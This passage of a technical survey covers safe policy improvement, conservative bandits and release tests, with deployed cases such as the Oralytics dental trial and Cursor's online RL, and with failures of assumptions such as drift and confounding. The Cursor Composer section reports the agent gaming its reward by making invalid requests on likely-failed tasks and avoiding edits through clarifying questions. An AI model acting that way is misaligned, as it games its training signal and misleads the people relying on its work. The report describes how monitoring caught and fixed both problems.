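SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities, which are hard to get when the baseline is, say, a group of doctors. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves guarantees for probabilities estimated from the log, and finds that SPIBB with these estimates usually performs about as well as the true baseline. A softer version, introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), had a better average than the baseline in the same tests, although its worst runs could be slightly worse.

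The algorithm in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) trains without these probabilities. It looks for "decision points", states in which some action appears at least $m$ times in the log and has done at least as well as the baseline's average there. It recommends changes only at those points. In all other states it returns "DEFER", and the existing decision-maker acts as before.

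The guarantee then depends only on the number $C$ of state-action pairs with at least $m$ records. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss compared with the baseline is at most

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac1m\log\frac{C}{\delta}}.$$

If 30 pairs in the 25-state grid have enough records, the bound with $m$ = 20 is 11.3 instead of 128. This is still useless for rewards of at most 1, but reducing it to 0.1 takes about 256,000 records per pair instead of 33 million. Adding states that the baseline rarely visits no longer weakens the bound.

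Sharma and colleagues also applied the method to intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. It deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time, and it was the only method tested whose estimated results were better than theirs. A doctor could review the few changes it proposed fairly quickly. But the improvement is an off-policy estimate, and nobody has used the method to treat patients. The version for continuous measurements such as blood pressure has a weaker guarantee, because it treats patients with similar measurements as if they were in the same state.

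### Abstaining and then testing

A learner that uses a release test can also limit which decisions it changes. Changing fewer decisions makes the test easier to pass, because people for whom the old and new policies agree add no noise to the estimated difference. Suppose one new policy changes everyone's treatment and gains 0.01 per person, while another changes treatment for only a fifth of people and gains 0.05 for each of them. Both gain 0.01 on average, but if the noise per changed decision is the same, certifying the second policy takes about a fifth as much data.

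*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to choices between two treatments. The algorithm finds the policy that looks best, along with others that the data can't clearly distinguish from it. Where two of these policies disagree, the right choice is uncertain, and the learner can abstain and leave the decision to the baseline. It receives a small bonus for each abstention, so a larger bonus leads to fewer changes from the baseline.

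The operator doesn't know the best bonus in advance, so the algorithm tries several, from smallest to largest, and returns the first policy that passes the test on held-out data. Sawarni and colleagues used five bonuses between 0 and 0.2 and divided δ = 0.05 equally among the tests, which gave each test 0.01. Certifying a given candidate at 0.01 takes twice as much data as at 0.05, so the gain from abstaining has to make up for the extra data needed.

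In simulations with at least 1,000 records, the abstaining method found improvements more often than both versions of HCPI and a method that tested only the policy that looked best. The policies it released also had the largest average gain. With 500 records or fewer, testing only the best-looking policy worked better. Over more than 2,000 runs, the abstaining method released a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. All of the data were synthetic, and the algorithm was given the probabilities with which the simulated people had received each treatment.

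### Testing after every interaction

All of these methods learn from a fixed batch of data. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) puts a release test inside a learner that runs continuously. Its Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) starts with a company's existing system, such as a search engine's ranking of documents. SEA trains a new policy on the logged interactions and updates it after each one. It switches to the new policy when the lower confidence bound on that policy's performance reaches the upper confidence bound on the current policy's performance. The new policy then collects data on actions that the old one rarely took, and the process repeats.

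SEA's rule accounts for uncertainty about the old policy, which HCPI's fixed floor does not, but it is stricter than necessary. If each estimate has a margin of 0.01, SEA requires an estimated gain of 0.02. If the errors are independent, a direct test of the difference would have a margin of 0.014 and need half as much data.

Jagerman and colleagues prove that at any one time, SEA avoids switching to a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With δ = 0.05, this allows a 10% chance of error per check, and SEA checks after every round. The sum of these chances reaches 100% after ten rounds, and some experiments ran for a million. SEA also trains and tests the new policy on the same log, although the bound assumes that the policy doesn't depend on the test data. The proof therefore gives little assurance about a whole run.

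The experiments are more encouraging, because SEA never switched to a worse policy on any of the six datasets. In three text-classification datasets, a policy earned a reward for each document it labelled correctly. In three document-ranking datasets, simulated users clicked on results. With the noisiest clicks, an ordinary online learner performed worse than the existing system on one ranking dataset, while SEA correctly left that system in place. On the other two ranking datasets, SEA also never switched and learned nothing useful, while the ordinary learner found better rankings.

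Jagerman and colleagues also tested a version of SEA without confidence bounds, which switched whenever the new policy's estimated reward was higher. They describe it as similar to common industry practice. It never fell below the existing system either, and it usually improved sooner than SEA. On one dataset of news posts, it had labelled 1,936 more documents correctly than the existing system after 10,000 rounds, compared with 1,083 for SEA. After a million rounds, the figures were about 564,000 and 540,000. In these tests, the bounds delayed improvement without preventing any visible harm. But the existing systems were easy to beat because they had learned from at most 1% of the training data. A company with a well-tuned system would see more new policies that perform about as well as the existing one, and comparing estimates without bounds is most likely to go wrong in those cases.

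### Tests for harms other than lost reward

A release test can cover any quantity that the data can bound. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) extends HCPI in this way, with what it calls "Seldonian" algorithms. The person using the algorithm defines one or more measures of harm and sets a limit and a failure probability for each. The algorithm selects a candidate with one part of the data and uses the rest to compute an upper confidence bound on each harm. If any bound exceeds its limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

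One of their experiments predicted students' university grades from entrance-exam scores. Standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within a chosen limit, but lost some accuracy. Another experiment adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with diabetes, on the condition that dangerously low blood sugar must not become more common. A method that only penalized low blood sugar in the reward sometimes returned a policy that broke this condition, while the Seldonian method did so no more often than the permitted rate.

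Unlike adding candidates, adding limits doesn't increase the chance of approving a bad candidate. A candidate that breaks a limit can get through only if the test for that limit wrongly passes it, which has probability at most δ. But each extra test makes it harder for a good candidate to get through. If a good candidate passes each of three independent tests with probability 0.8, it passes all three with probability about 0.51.

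An operator can also use these tests to protect each group of users separately. A separate floor for each group would rule out the first section's policy, which earned nothing from a tenth of visitors. But that group supplies only a tenth of the data, so its margin is about three times as wide as the one for all visitors. An update that benefits everyone equally may fail because the smallest group has too few records to show the benefit.

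## How learners on live users are supervised in practice

Researchers have mostly tested the guarantees in the preceding sections on simulated users or old records. Operators of learners that serve real people rely mainly on simpler safeguards, such as limits on each action's probability, alarms, prepared fallbacks and live comparisons of old and new versions. None of the operators below reports using a conservative bandit. Adobe comes closest to the theory because its researchers compute a lower confidence bound before a policy goes live.

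### A dental trial with limits on every probability

Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the app with 79 dental patients in Los Angeles from September 2023 to July 2024. Each participant used the app and an electric toothbrush with sensors for 70 days. Twice a day, the learner chose whether to send a prompt an hour before the person's usual brushing time.

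The reward was brushing quality, measured in seconds, minus a penalty for prompts that might make later ones less effective. One part of the penalty applied if the person had recently brushed well and received many prompts. Another applied whenever the number of recent prompts passed a second threshold.

The learner was a contextual bandit based on Thompson sampling. It predicted the effect of a prompt from the time of day, the person's recent brushing, the number of recent prompts and whether they had opened the app the day before. All participants shared one linear model, which the system updated every Sunday.

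Ordinary Thompson sampling sends a prompt with a probability equal to the learner's current belief that the prompt will help. That probability can approach 0 or 1. Oralytics instead used an S-shaped function of the prompt's estimated effect $x$,

$$\rho(x)=0.2+\frac{0.6}{(1+c\,e^{-bx})^k},$$

and averaged it over the plausible values of $x$. The constants $b$, $c$ and $k$ set the curve's shape. Every prompt therefore had a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and a participant could expect between 28 and 112 prompts over her 140 decisions.

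These limits hold with certainty because they don't depend on any estimate. But they restrict only how often the learner acts, whatever effect its actions have. If prompts made someone brush less, she would still get one at a fifth of decision points on average. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* that the limits are there to give later statistical analyses enough power.

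The limits also make the log suitable for off-policy evaluation, and *reBandit* (2024) gives this as a reason for using the same range in a related trial. The importance weight for a single decision is at most 1/0.2 = 5, but the weights for a whole course of 140 decisions would multiply to enormous values. The log is therefore much better for evaluating a change to one prompt than for evaluating a new policy over all 70 days.

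After the trial, Trella and colleagues checked whether the learner had detected real effects. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in that situation, and compared the results with the learner's estimates from the real trial. Evening prompts seemed to help people who had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. In another situation, the estimated benefit rose during the trial, but simulations with no benefit showed a similar pattern.

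The researchers also simulated a version with a separate model for each person. Average brushing time was 69.4 seconds, compared with 69.7 for the shared model, which pooled participants' data. For the participant at the 25th percentile of brushing time, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The trial had no control group, so it can't show how participants would have brushed without the app's coaching. A follow-up trial is meant to measure this. Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence Randomized Controlled Trial* describes a control group that gets ordinary instruction and standard feedback on brushing for 19 weeks. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists 230 participants and a completion date of September 2027.

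### Alarms and prepared fallbacks

The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the Oralytics trial, require researchers to register such trials in advance. Changing the algorithm during the trial would make the results hard to interpret, so the team had to decide beforehand what the system would do when something failed.

Every morning, the system drew up a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days and made it available to each participant's phone. The first day's choices used current data, those for the rest of the first two weeks used partly guessed data, and later ones used a probability of 0.5. If the phone didn't get a new schedule, it followed the last one it had. The fallbacks came into use several times:

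| Failure | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The learning service went down twice, for two days each time | 23, then 24 | Follow the last schedule saved on the phone |
| The service lost its database connection three times | 1, 1 and 5 | Send each prompt with probability 0.5 |
| Data on app use were missing twice, for eight days in total | 1 each time | Leave the affected data out of the weekly update |

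The automatic checks didn't catch everything. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) report in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that staff noticed only a few participants had any prompts scheduled. Another part of the software had stopped waiting for the schedules too early and sent out blank ones. An engineering fault also spoiled the records of 7 of the 79 participants.

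The same research group ran MiWaves, an app to help people aged 18 to 25 reduce their cannabis use. Its learner chose twice a day whether to send a prompt and updated itself daily. The reward was engagement with the app, which the designers assumed would lead to less cannabis use. At the start of the trial, the team removed some fraudulent participants, but this information didn't reach the learner, so it assigned some people treatments meant for others. The team fixed the error within a day.

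Trella and colleagues sort problems into three levels. Red problems harm participants' experience or the usefulness of the data, yellow ones stop the learner from learning or personalizing, and green ones only need documentation. Oralytics counted it as a red problem if a participant got a prompt at every decision in a week, or at none. MiWaves set an alarm to go off if a participant got prompts at more than 80% of the week's decisions, or fewer than 20%.

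Neither trial recorded a problem of this kind, which is surprising for MiWaves. If each prompt has a probability of 0.5, a participant has about a 1.3% chance of getting at least 12 or at most 2 prompts in a week with 14 decisions. With 122 participants over four weeks, chance alone should have set off about six alarms. Probabilities may have differed a lot between each person's mornings and evenings, which would make extreme weeks rarer, or the check may have missed some cases. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, suggest stress-testing monitoring systems to make sure they catch failures.

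Unlike a conservative bandit, Oralytics had no rule that compared participants' brushing with a required level. It used its fallbacks only when software or data failed. If the learner had wrongly estimated that prompts were harmful, it would have sent fewer until new data corrected the error. The minimum probability of 0.2 for sending a prompt at least kept such data coming in.

### Cursor's frequent releases

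Cursor is a code editor with built-in language models. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and she can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on users' responses.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the user would accept with probability $p$, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

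$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere.

Training uses the policy gradient, which shows how to change the model's parameters θ to raise the average reward $J$:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s,\theta)\big].$$

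Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's suggestion and $R$ is the reward. An accepted suggestion becomes more likely in similar situations, and a rejected one less likely.

This formula needs suggestions from the model being updated. After one update, the existing data come from an older version. Importance weights could correct for the difference, but Cursor instead releases the new version and collects fresh data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

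Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. If every user got each new version, it would handle about 33 million requests in two hours, and a fault that affected one request in a million would occur about 33 times. Jain doesn't say what share of users get a new version, and doesn't describe any safety test or fallback. Users can ignore a bad suggestion, so most mistakes only distract them for a moment.

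The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changes (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain is fewer interruptions. If users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands. Each cycle takes about five hours:

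1. The company collects users' interactions with the current version and converts their responses into rewards.
2. It updates the model.
3. It runs the new version on several test suites to check for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it's unclear how precise these figures are.

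The company also describes two ways in which Composer learned to exploit its reward. At first, training discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. The company fixed this by counting such requests as failures.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the agent's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. The company noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

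A formal release test on the same reward could have approved both behaviours, because both helped the agent avoid penalties. A separate measurement, the editing rate, revealed the second problem. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward exploits are more likely to be caught with real users than in simulations, because people trying to get work done will notice them. But users have to experience the behaviour first, and their reactions help only if the company measures them.

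### Adobe's bounds before release

Adobe's researchers estimate a policy's performance before any user encounters it. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes work on recommending ads, software tutorials and places to visit. The ad system learns from the complete histories of website visitors, with a reward of 1 for each click.

It aims for clicks per visitor instead of per visit, because a good policy can bring people back. Suppose one policy gets 10 clicks from 100 people who each visit once, and another gets 20 clicks from 100 people who each visit four times. The second policy gets half as many clicks per visit but twice as many per visitor. A floor on clicks per visit could reject the second policy even though it gets more clicks overall.

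The researchers divide visitors into training, validation and test groups. At each iteration, the learning algorithm improves its predictions of the future clicks that follow each ad, but the performance of the resulting policy goes up and down. The researchers therefore use off-policy evaluation on the validation group to pick the best policy, which they then evaluate on the test group.

This setup meets several conditions of the theorems. A random policy chose the ads for the validation and test groups, so the logged probabilities are known and no ad is missing. Rewards are never negative, and no visitor belongs to more than one group. The click-by-click system used for comparison also chooses some ads at random. With five ads and an exploration rate of 10%, it would show each of the four lower-ranked ads 2.5% of the time, which keeps the next log usable.

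The guarantee is exact only with the strict bound, but Theocharous and colleagues also offer two approximate alternatives, the t-test and the bootstrap. All three describe the visitors in the log, and trends and seasons can change how later visitors respond. They report that their long-term method did better than the click-by-click one, but this comparison uses historical data, so it doesn't show how often policies would fall below their bounds after release.

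### What a staged rollout can detect

A log can't show how users respond to actions that the old policy never took, or what goes wrong when new software has to run for thousands of people. To find out, a company can release an update in stages:

1. It gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users, say 1%.
2. It compares their results with those of users on the old version, using metrics that it chose in advance.
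3. If a metric falls too far, it stops and restores the old version.
4. Otherwise it expands to 10%, then 50%, then everyone, and repeats the comparison at each stage.

Oralytics also expanded gradually, starting with a 10-person pilot and then adding about five participants every two weeks in the main trial. One of the failures with app data occurred because requests exceeded a limit as more people joined. The pilot was too small to reveal this, so a successful early stage doesn't rule out problems that appear only with more users.

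Rare harms also take many users to detect. If a harm affects each user independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing at least one case among $n$ users is $1-(1-p)^n$. For this to reach 95%,

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

If a harm affects one user in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 users for a 95% chance that at least one is affected. If only one in ten affected users reports the harm, the company needs about 30,000 users for a 95% chance of at least one report, and about 30 of those users will be harmed on average.

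If 3,000 users report no harm and every case would have been detected, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about one in 1,000. A million users could still experience up to about 1,000 cases. A harm with a rate of one in 10,000 would have only a 26% chance of appearing among the first 3,000 users.

Detection is harder still if the harm already occurs under the old version. Suppose an update doubles the rate of harm from one in 1,000 users to two in 1,000. A single case doesn't show that the update is at fault, so the company has to compare users on the old version with users on the new one. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the increase, it needs about 18,500 users in each group. The update would cause about 18 extra cases during the test.

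The stopping rule determines what a successful stage means. Suppose 5% of users click on the old page, and the company tests a new page on 1,000 users. If it stops only when the click rate is significantly below 5%, a page with a true rate of 4%, a fifth lower, will pass more than half the time. Expanding only if the lower confidence bound is at least 4.5% protects users much better, but a page exactly as good as the old one then needs about 5,100 users for a 50% chance of passing. If the company checks the results repeatedly, either rule needs an adjustment, such as a confidence sequence.

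The size of each stage limits the loss even if the metrics miss the problem. When rewards can't be negative, a release to 1% of users can lose at most 1% of expected reward, and a release to half of them can lose up to 50%. But harms that develop slowly may not appear during a short stage. If a new version is released every five hours, more than 30 others could follow before a harm that takes a week to appear is visible, and it would be difficult to work out which version caused it.

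### How the systems compare with the theorems

The table compares each system with the closest guarantee from the earlier sections.

| System | Closest guarantee | What the operators report | What a guarantee would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics and MiWaves | Conservative contextual bandits | A linear model and known probabilities for every action | A baseline, a required level of reward and a check before each action |
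| Cursor Tab | Safe policy improvement | Fresh data from each new version | A performance floor, a failure probability and a safety test |
| Cursor Composer | Safe policy improvement | A check on test suites before each release | A failure probability, and a test on data that represent users |
| Adobe's ads | Safe policy improvement | Lower confidence bounds from separate test data | The strict bound, and users whose behaviour stays the same |

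A conservative bandit would probably have suited Oralytics poorly. The trial had about 11,000 decisions. In the earlier worked example, Conservative UCB played the default arm in about 11,500 of its first 15,300 rounds. That example had more actions and no user features, but it suggests that a conservative bandit would have played the baseline for much of the trial. UCB algorithms also choose actions without randomness, but the trial's main purpose was to measure the effect of prompts by randomizing them.

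Cursor has much more data, but it also releases new versions much more often. At one release every five hours, Composer would have about 1,750 releases a year. If each had a 5% chance of error, the proven limit on the chance of at least one error would reach 100% in about four days. With the decreasing schedule from the previous section and the empirical Bernstein bound, the 1,750th test in the Zonlex example would need about 84,000 visits, five times as many as a single test.

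A service with hundreds of millions of daily requests could collect that many observations quickly, although requests from the same user aren't independent. Evaluating a new version of Composer from old logs is harder, because its responses are long sequences of choices and importance-weighted estimates would be too noisy to use. A formal test would therefore need data from users of the new version. Cursor could collect it in the first stage of a rollout, and expand the rollout only once the lower bound reached the floor.

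## When users and conditions break the assumptions

A safety guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. The proofs so far assume that reward rates stay fixed, the reward model has the right form, the log shows what influenced past actions, users don't affect one another, outcomes arrive promptly, and the records are genuine. A live service can break any of these assumptions, often with no visible effect on the safety check.

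### Changing conditions

Conservative UCB assumes that the default arm's mean reward never changes. Suppose Zonlex's old page initially earns 0.5 per visitor, so a 10% limit sets the floor at 0.45. Demand then rises, and the old page would now earn 0.6. The floor stays at 0.45, which is 75% of the new baseline instead of 90%. If another page earns 0.51, the learner ranks it above the default arm, whose recorded value is still 0.5. Visitors to that page bring in 15% less than they would on the old page. The learner's recorded budget keeps growing, so nothing prompts it to return to the default arm, where new data would reveal the change.

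A learner that estimates the default arm's mean by averaging all past default rounds adapts slowly when that mean changes. If the arm averages 0.5 over 11,500 default rounds and then rises to 0.6, the learner needs another 11,500 default rounds to bring its estimate up to 0.55.

Changes in the alternatives are less dangerous than changes in the default. The pessimistic budget counts the rewards that past pulls actually produced, minus a margin for luck, and that total remains valid if an arm gets worse. Only the reward assumed for the next pull can be out of date, so the learner can fall below the limit by at most one round's reward. Regret may still rise sharply. This difference explains why Wu and colleagues could let the alternatives change arbitrarily in their adversarial setting but kept the default arm's reward fixed.

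The simplest repair is to keep a small random group of visitors on the old page permanently and set the floor from their recent results. This works if conditions change slowly compared with the time needed to measure them. Das, Radji and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation*, suggest measuring each action by its difference from a control at the same site, with farms as their main example. A good season that adds 0.1 to every treatment leaves these differences unchanged, but one that helps only some treatments changes them.

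Measuring differences from the control also means that a percentage limit would permit no loss, because the control's difference from itself is zero and 90% of zero is zero. The operator would have to permit a fixed amount instead, such as 0.05 below the control.

Das and colleagues' algorithm, Dri-MED, allows the noise to change over time but requires mean rewards to stay fixed. It aims to keep the reward of every decision above a certain share of the baseline's. They prove an upper limit on the expected number of decisions that miss this target, and the limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of unknown parameters. The proof doesn't rule out misses or limit how large each one can be. Their experiments use synthetic data.

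Release tests also assume that the future resembles the log. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate when this assumption fails. Using only recent data reduces the error from drift but leaves fewer records for each test.

Suppose a candidate page's click rate falls steadily from 0.060 to 0.042 over ten months, and the floor is 0.045. The average is 0.051, so with enough data the page passes. Next month its rate will be 0.040, below the floor. A straight line fitted to the monthly rates would predict this, but a forecast is less certain than an average. If the monthly estimates are equally precise, the forecast's margin of error is about 2.2 times as wide, so matching the average's precision takes 4.7 times as much data.

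Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, build a release test on such forecasts. Their algorithm, SPIN, does the following:

1. It uses importance weights to estimate what a policy would have earned in each past episode.
2. It fits a curve to these estimates and extends it to a future episode.
3. It randomly flips the signs of the curve's errors, refits the curve many times and uses the spread of the forecasts to compute confidence bounds.
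4. It releases the candidate if the lower bound on its future performance exceeds the upper bound on the current policy's future performance. Each bound gets half of the permitted failure probability.

SPIN was compared with a test that ignores drift, using a simulated recommender whose users' interests follow a seasonal cycle. Both tests were designed to limit the chance of releasing a policy worse than the existing one to 5%.

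| Speed of drift | Violations, test ignoring drift | Violations, SPIN | Improvement, test ignoring drift | Improvement, SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Slow | 19.8% | 4.7% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Medium | 15.3% | 6.4% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Fast | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The ordinary test was most dangerous under slow drift, so an operator can't dismiss drift just because it is slow. Fast drift made past results vary more, which widened the confidence intervals, so the test approved fewer changes. When conditions stay the same, SPIN finds less improvement than the ordinary test, as the first row shows.

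SPIN assumes that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend that the chosen family of curves can represent. Sudden jumps break this assumption, and so does drift that the system itself causes, for example when its recommendations change users' tastes. Even with a correct curve, the proof holds only in the limit as the history grows. SPIN also reuses old test data, as Daedalus2 does.

Some assumption about performance is necessary, because a small change in the environment can have large effects. Chandak and colleagues prove a bound on how much a policy's performance can change between episodes. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, total reward lies between −20 and 20. If the probabilities of moving between states change by a total of 0.01 per episode, the bound allows performance to change by up to 3.8 per episode, so after eleven episodes it allows any value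 in that range.

If the changes repeat, an analyst can use records from similar times. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) does this with an estimator called OPFV. Suppose a page earns 0.04 on weekdays and 0.10 at weekends, an average of 0.057 over the week, and Zonlex wants to know what it will earn next weekend. OPFV gives weekend records an extra weight of 3.5, because two days in seven are weekend days, and gives weekday records zero weight. It then uses a reward model to adjust for other changes over time.

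The estimate is unbiased if the model predicts those other changes correctly on average. Narrower categories of time reduce the bias but leave fewer records, and using only weekends already nearly doubles the margin. Shimizu and colleagues found OPFV more accurate than earlier methods on synthetic data and real recommendation data. OPFV estimates future value, so a release test would still need a confidence bound around the estimate.

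Limits on harm can change too. According to *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024), Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that if an adversary chooses the changes, no algorithm can shrink both its average violation and its average regret to zero. Regret here compares the learner with the best action that meets the limits on average. Later work therefore relaxes the goal or restricts the changes. Si Salem (2026), in *Bandits in Flux*, lets the learner exceed the limits at times and proves a bound on the total violation. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) aims for zero violations but requires the limits to change slowly.

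A certified set of actions can also become outdated. In the earlier machine example, a safety score of 0.6 at setting 0.5 certified every setting from 0.2 to 0.8. If the score can also drift by 0.01 an hour, after 30 hours the same measurement guarantees only 0.3 and certifies settings from 0.35 to 0.65. After 60 hours it guarantees only 0 and certifies only setting 0.5. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) corrects for drift in a similar way with an algorithm called TVSafeOpt. In its tests, TVSafeOpt's certified sets stayed within the truly safe region, while those of ordinary SafeOpt included unsafe settings. The correction depends on an accurate assumption about how fast conditions can change.

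### A reward model of the wrong form

Kazerouni and colleagues prove that their confidence ellipsoid contains the true weights if expected reward is linear in the features. If it isn't linear, no true weights exist, and an action that passes the safety check may be unsafe.

The earlier headline has weights of 0.6 for sport and 0.2 for politics, so the linear model predicts a click rate of 0.4 for a visitor who splits her reading equally between the two. Suppose such visitors actually click with probability 0.1, perhaps because they have already read the story. Suppose too that the baseline gets a click rate of 0.4 from them, and a stage-wise limit requires at least 0.36.

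With 400 pure sport readers and 24 pure politics readers in the data, the prediction's margin is 0.31. The interval runs from 0.09 to 0.71, so it includes the true rate, and the check correctly rejects the headline. More data makes the guarantee fail. With 10,000 readers of each kind, the margin shrinks to 0.02 and the lower bound rises to 0.38, so the check approves a headline that earns a quarter of what the baseline does.

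Data on mixed readers corrects this only slowly, because the model also has to fit all 20,000 earlier readers. After 1,000 mixed readers have seen the headline and about 100 have clicked, the model still predicts 0.386 and the headline still passes.

If the limit applies to the running total, the learner can guard against model errors by counting the rewards it has received instead of those the model predicts, as CLUCB2 and GenCB do. The total then includes the poor results from mixed readers, whatever form the model takes. This doesn't help with a limit on every round, because checking that limit always requires a prediction for the next user.

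For a stage-wise limit, the operator can assume that the true reward is always within some distance of the linear model and add that distance to the margin. But covering this example would require a distance of at least 0.3, which would rule out most exploration. It is better to use a more flexible model and compare its predictions with outcomes separately for each type of user. That requires enough data on each type, and someone has to choose the types.

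Smoothness assumptions can fail in the same way. If the machine's score can change by 4 per unit instead of the assumed 2, a score of 0.6 at setting 0.5 guarantees safety only for settings from 0.35 to 0.65, but SafeOpt would certify settings up to 0.8.

Release tests that use importance weights avoid this problem because they don't need a reward model, but the tester must know why the log contains the actions it does.

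### Causes missing from the log

Off-policy evaluation assumes that the log includes everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. These influences are called confounders, and they often go unrecorded when people made the decisions. This can also happen in automated systems, for example if a filter replaces some of the chosen ads after the log has recorded the original choice.

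Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, but the log doesn't record severity. The doctors treat 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Recovery rates are as follows:

| Patients | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mild | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| All patients in the log | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Treatment helps both kinds of patient, but it appears harmful in the log because most treated patients were severely ill. The doctors' own policy has a recovery rate of 0.64. A release test that requires at least this rate would approve a policy of never treating anyone, because that policy's estimated rate is 0.70, although its true rate is 0.55. More records of the same kind would reduce the estimate's statistical uncertainty without correcting the error.

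A sensitivity bound shows how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn a result. In a common version, the analyst assumes hidden factors change the odds of an action by at most a factor of Γ. If half of the patients in a log went untreated, for example, the apparent odds are 1 to 1 and each untreated patient's importance weight is 2. Under the analyst's assumption, the correct weight could be anything from $1+1/\Gamma$ to $1+\Gamma$.

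To find the worst case, the analyst gives the smallest weight to the 70% of untreated patients who recovered and the largest to the 30% who didn't. Dividing by the total weight gives a lower bound of

$$\frac{0.7\,(1+1/\Gamma)}{0.7\,(1+1/\Gamma)+0.3\,(1+\Gamma)}=\frac{0.7}{0.7+0.3\,\Gamma}.$$

With Γ = 1, meaning no hidden influence, the bound is 0.70. It falls below the floor of 0.64 once Γ exceeds about 1.31. In the example, the odds of going untreated are 1 to 4 for severe patients and 4 to 1 for mild patients, so the correct value of Γ is 4. The bound is then 0.37, and the test rejects the policy even before allowing for sampling error.

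An analyst can't determine the correct Γ from the log. They can check how much the recorded factors change the odds and argue that hidden ones are unlikely to matter more, but this is a judgement. Randomizing at least some decisions and recording the probabilities, as the Oralytics trial did, is more reliable because the system's choices then can't depend on anything hidden.

### Users who affect one another

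Nearly all of these methods also assume that there is no interference, meaning that one user's treatment does not affect another user's outcome. Das and colleagues state this explicitly for their sites. The assumption fails in a marketplace where customers compete for the same goods, or in a social network where users share what they see.

Suppose a shop has 50 items and 100 visitors a day. On the old page, half of the visitors want to buy, so everyone who wants an item gets one. A new page raises the share who want to buy to 0.8, and the learner shows it to half of the visitors. Now 40 visitors to the new page and 25 visitors to the old one want an item. If the 50 items go to these 65 visitors at random, the purchase rate is about 0.62 on the new page and 0.38 on the old page.

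The new page appears to raise purchases by 60%, but the shop still sells 50 items. Visitors to the old page are 23% less likely to get an item than before the experiment. A conservative check that uses these visitors as the baseline misses this loss, because the learner has made the baseline itself worse.

Interference can also hide harm. If some visitors receive a false story and pass it on to friends in the control group, harm rises in both groups, so the difference between them understates the story's effect.

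The usual repair is to assign whole cities or time periods to one version. This assumes that effects don't spread between cities, or that they end before the next period begins. It also makes the data less informative, because users in one city tend to have similar results. If each city has $m$ users whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

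With 20 cities of 5,000 users and a correlation of 0.01, this factor is about 51, so the 100,000 users provide as much information as about 2,000 independent ones. Treating all 100,000 as independent would make the lower bound's margin only a seventh as wide as it should be.

### Late and lasting effects

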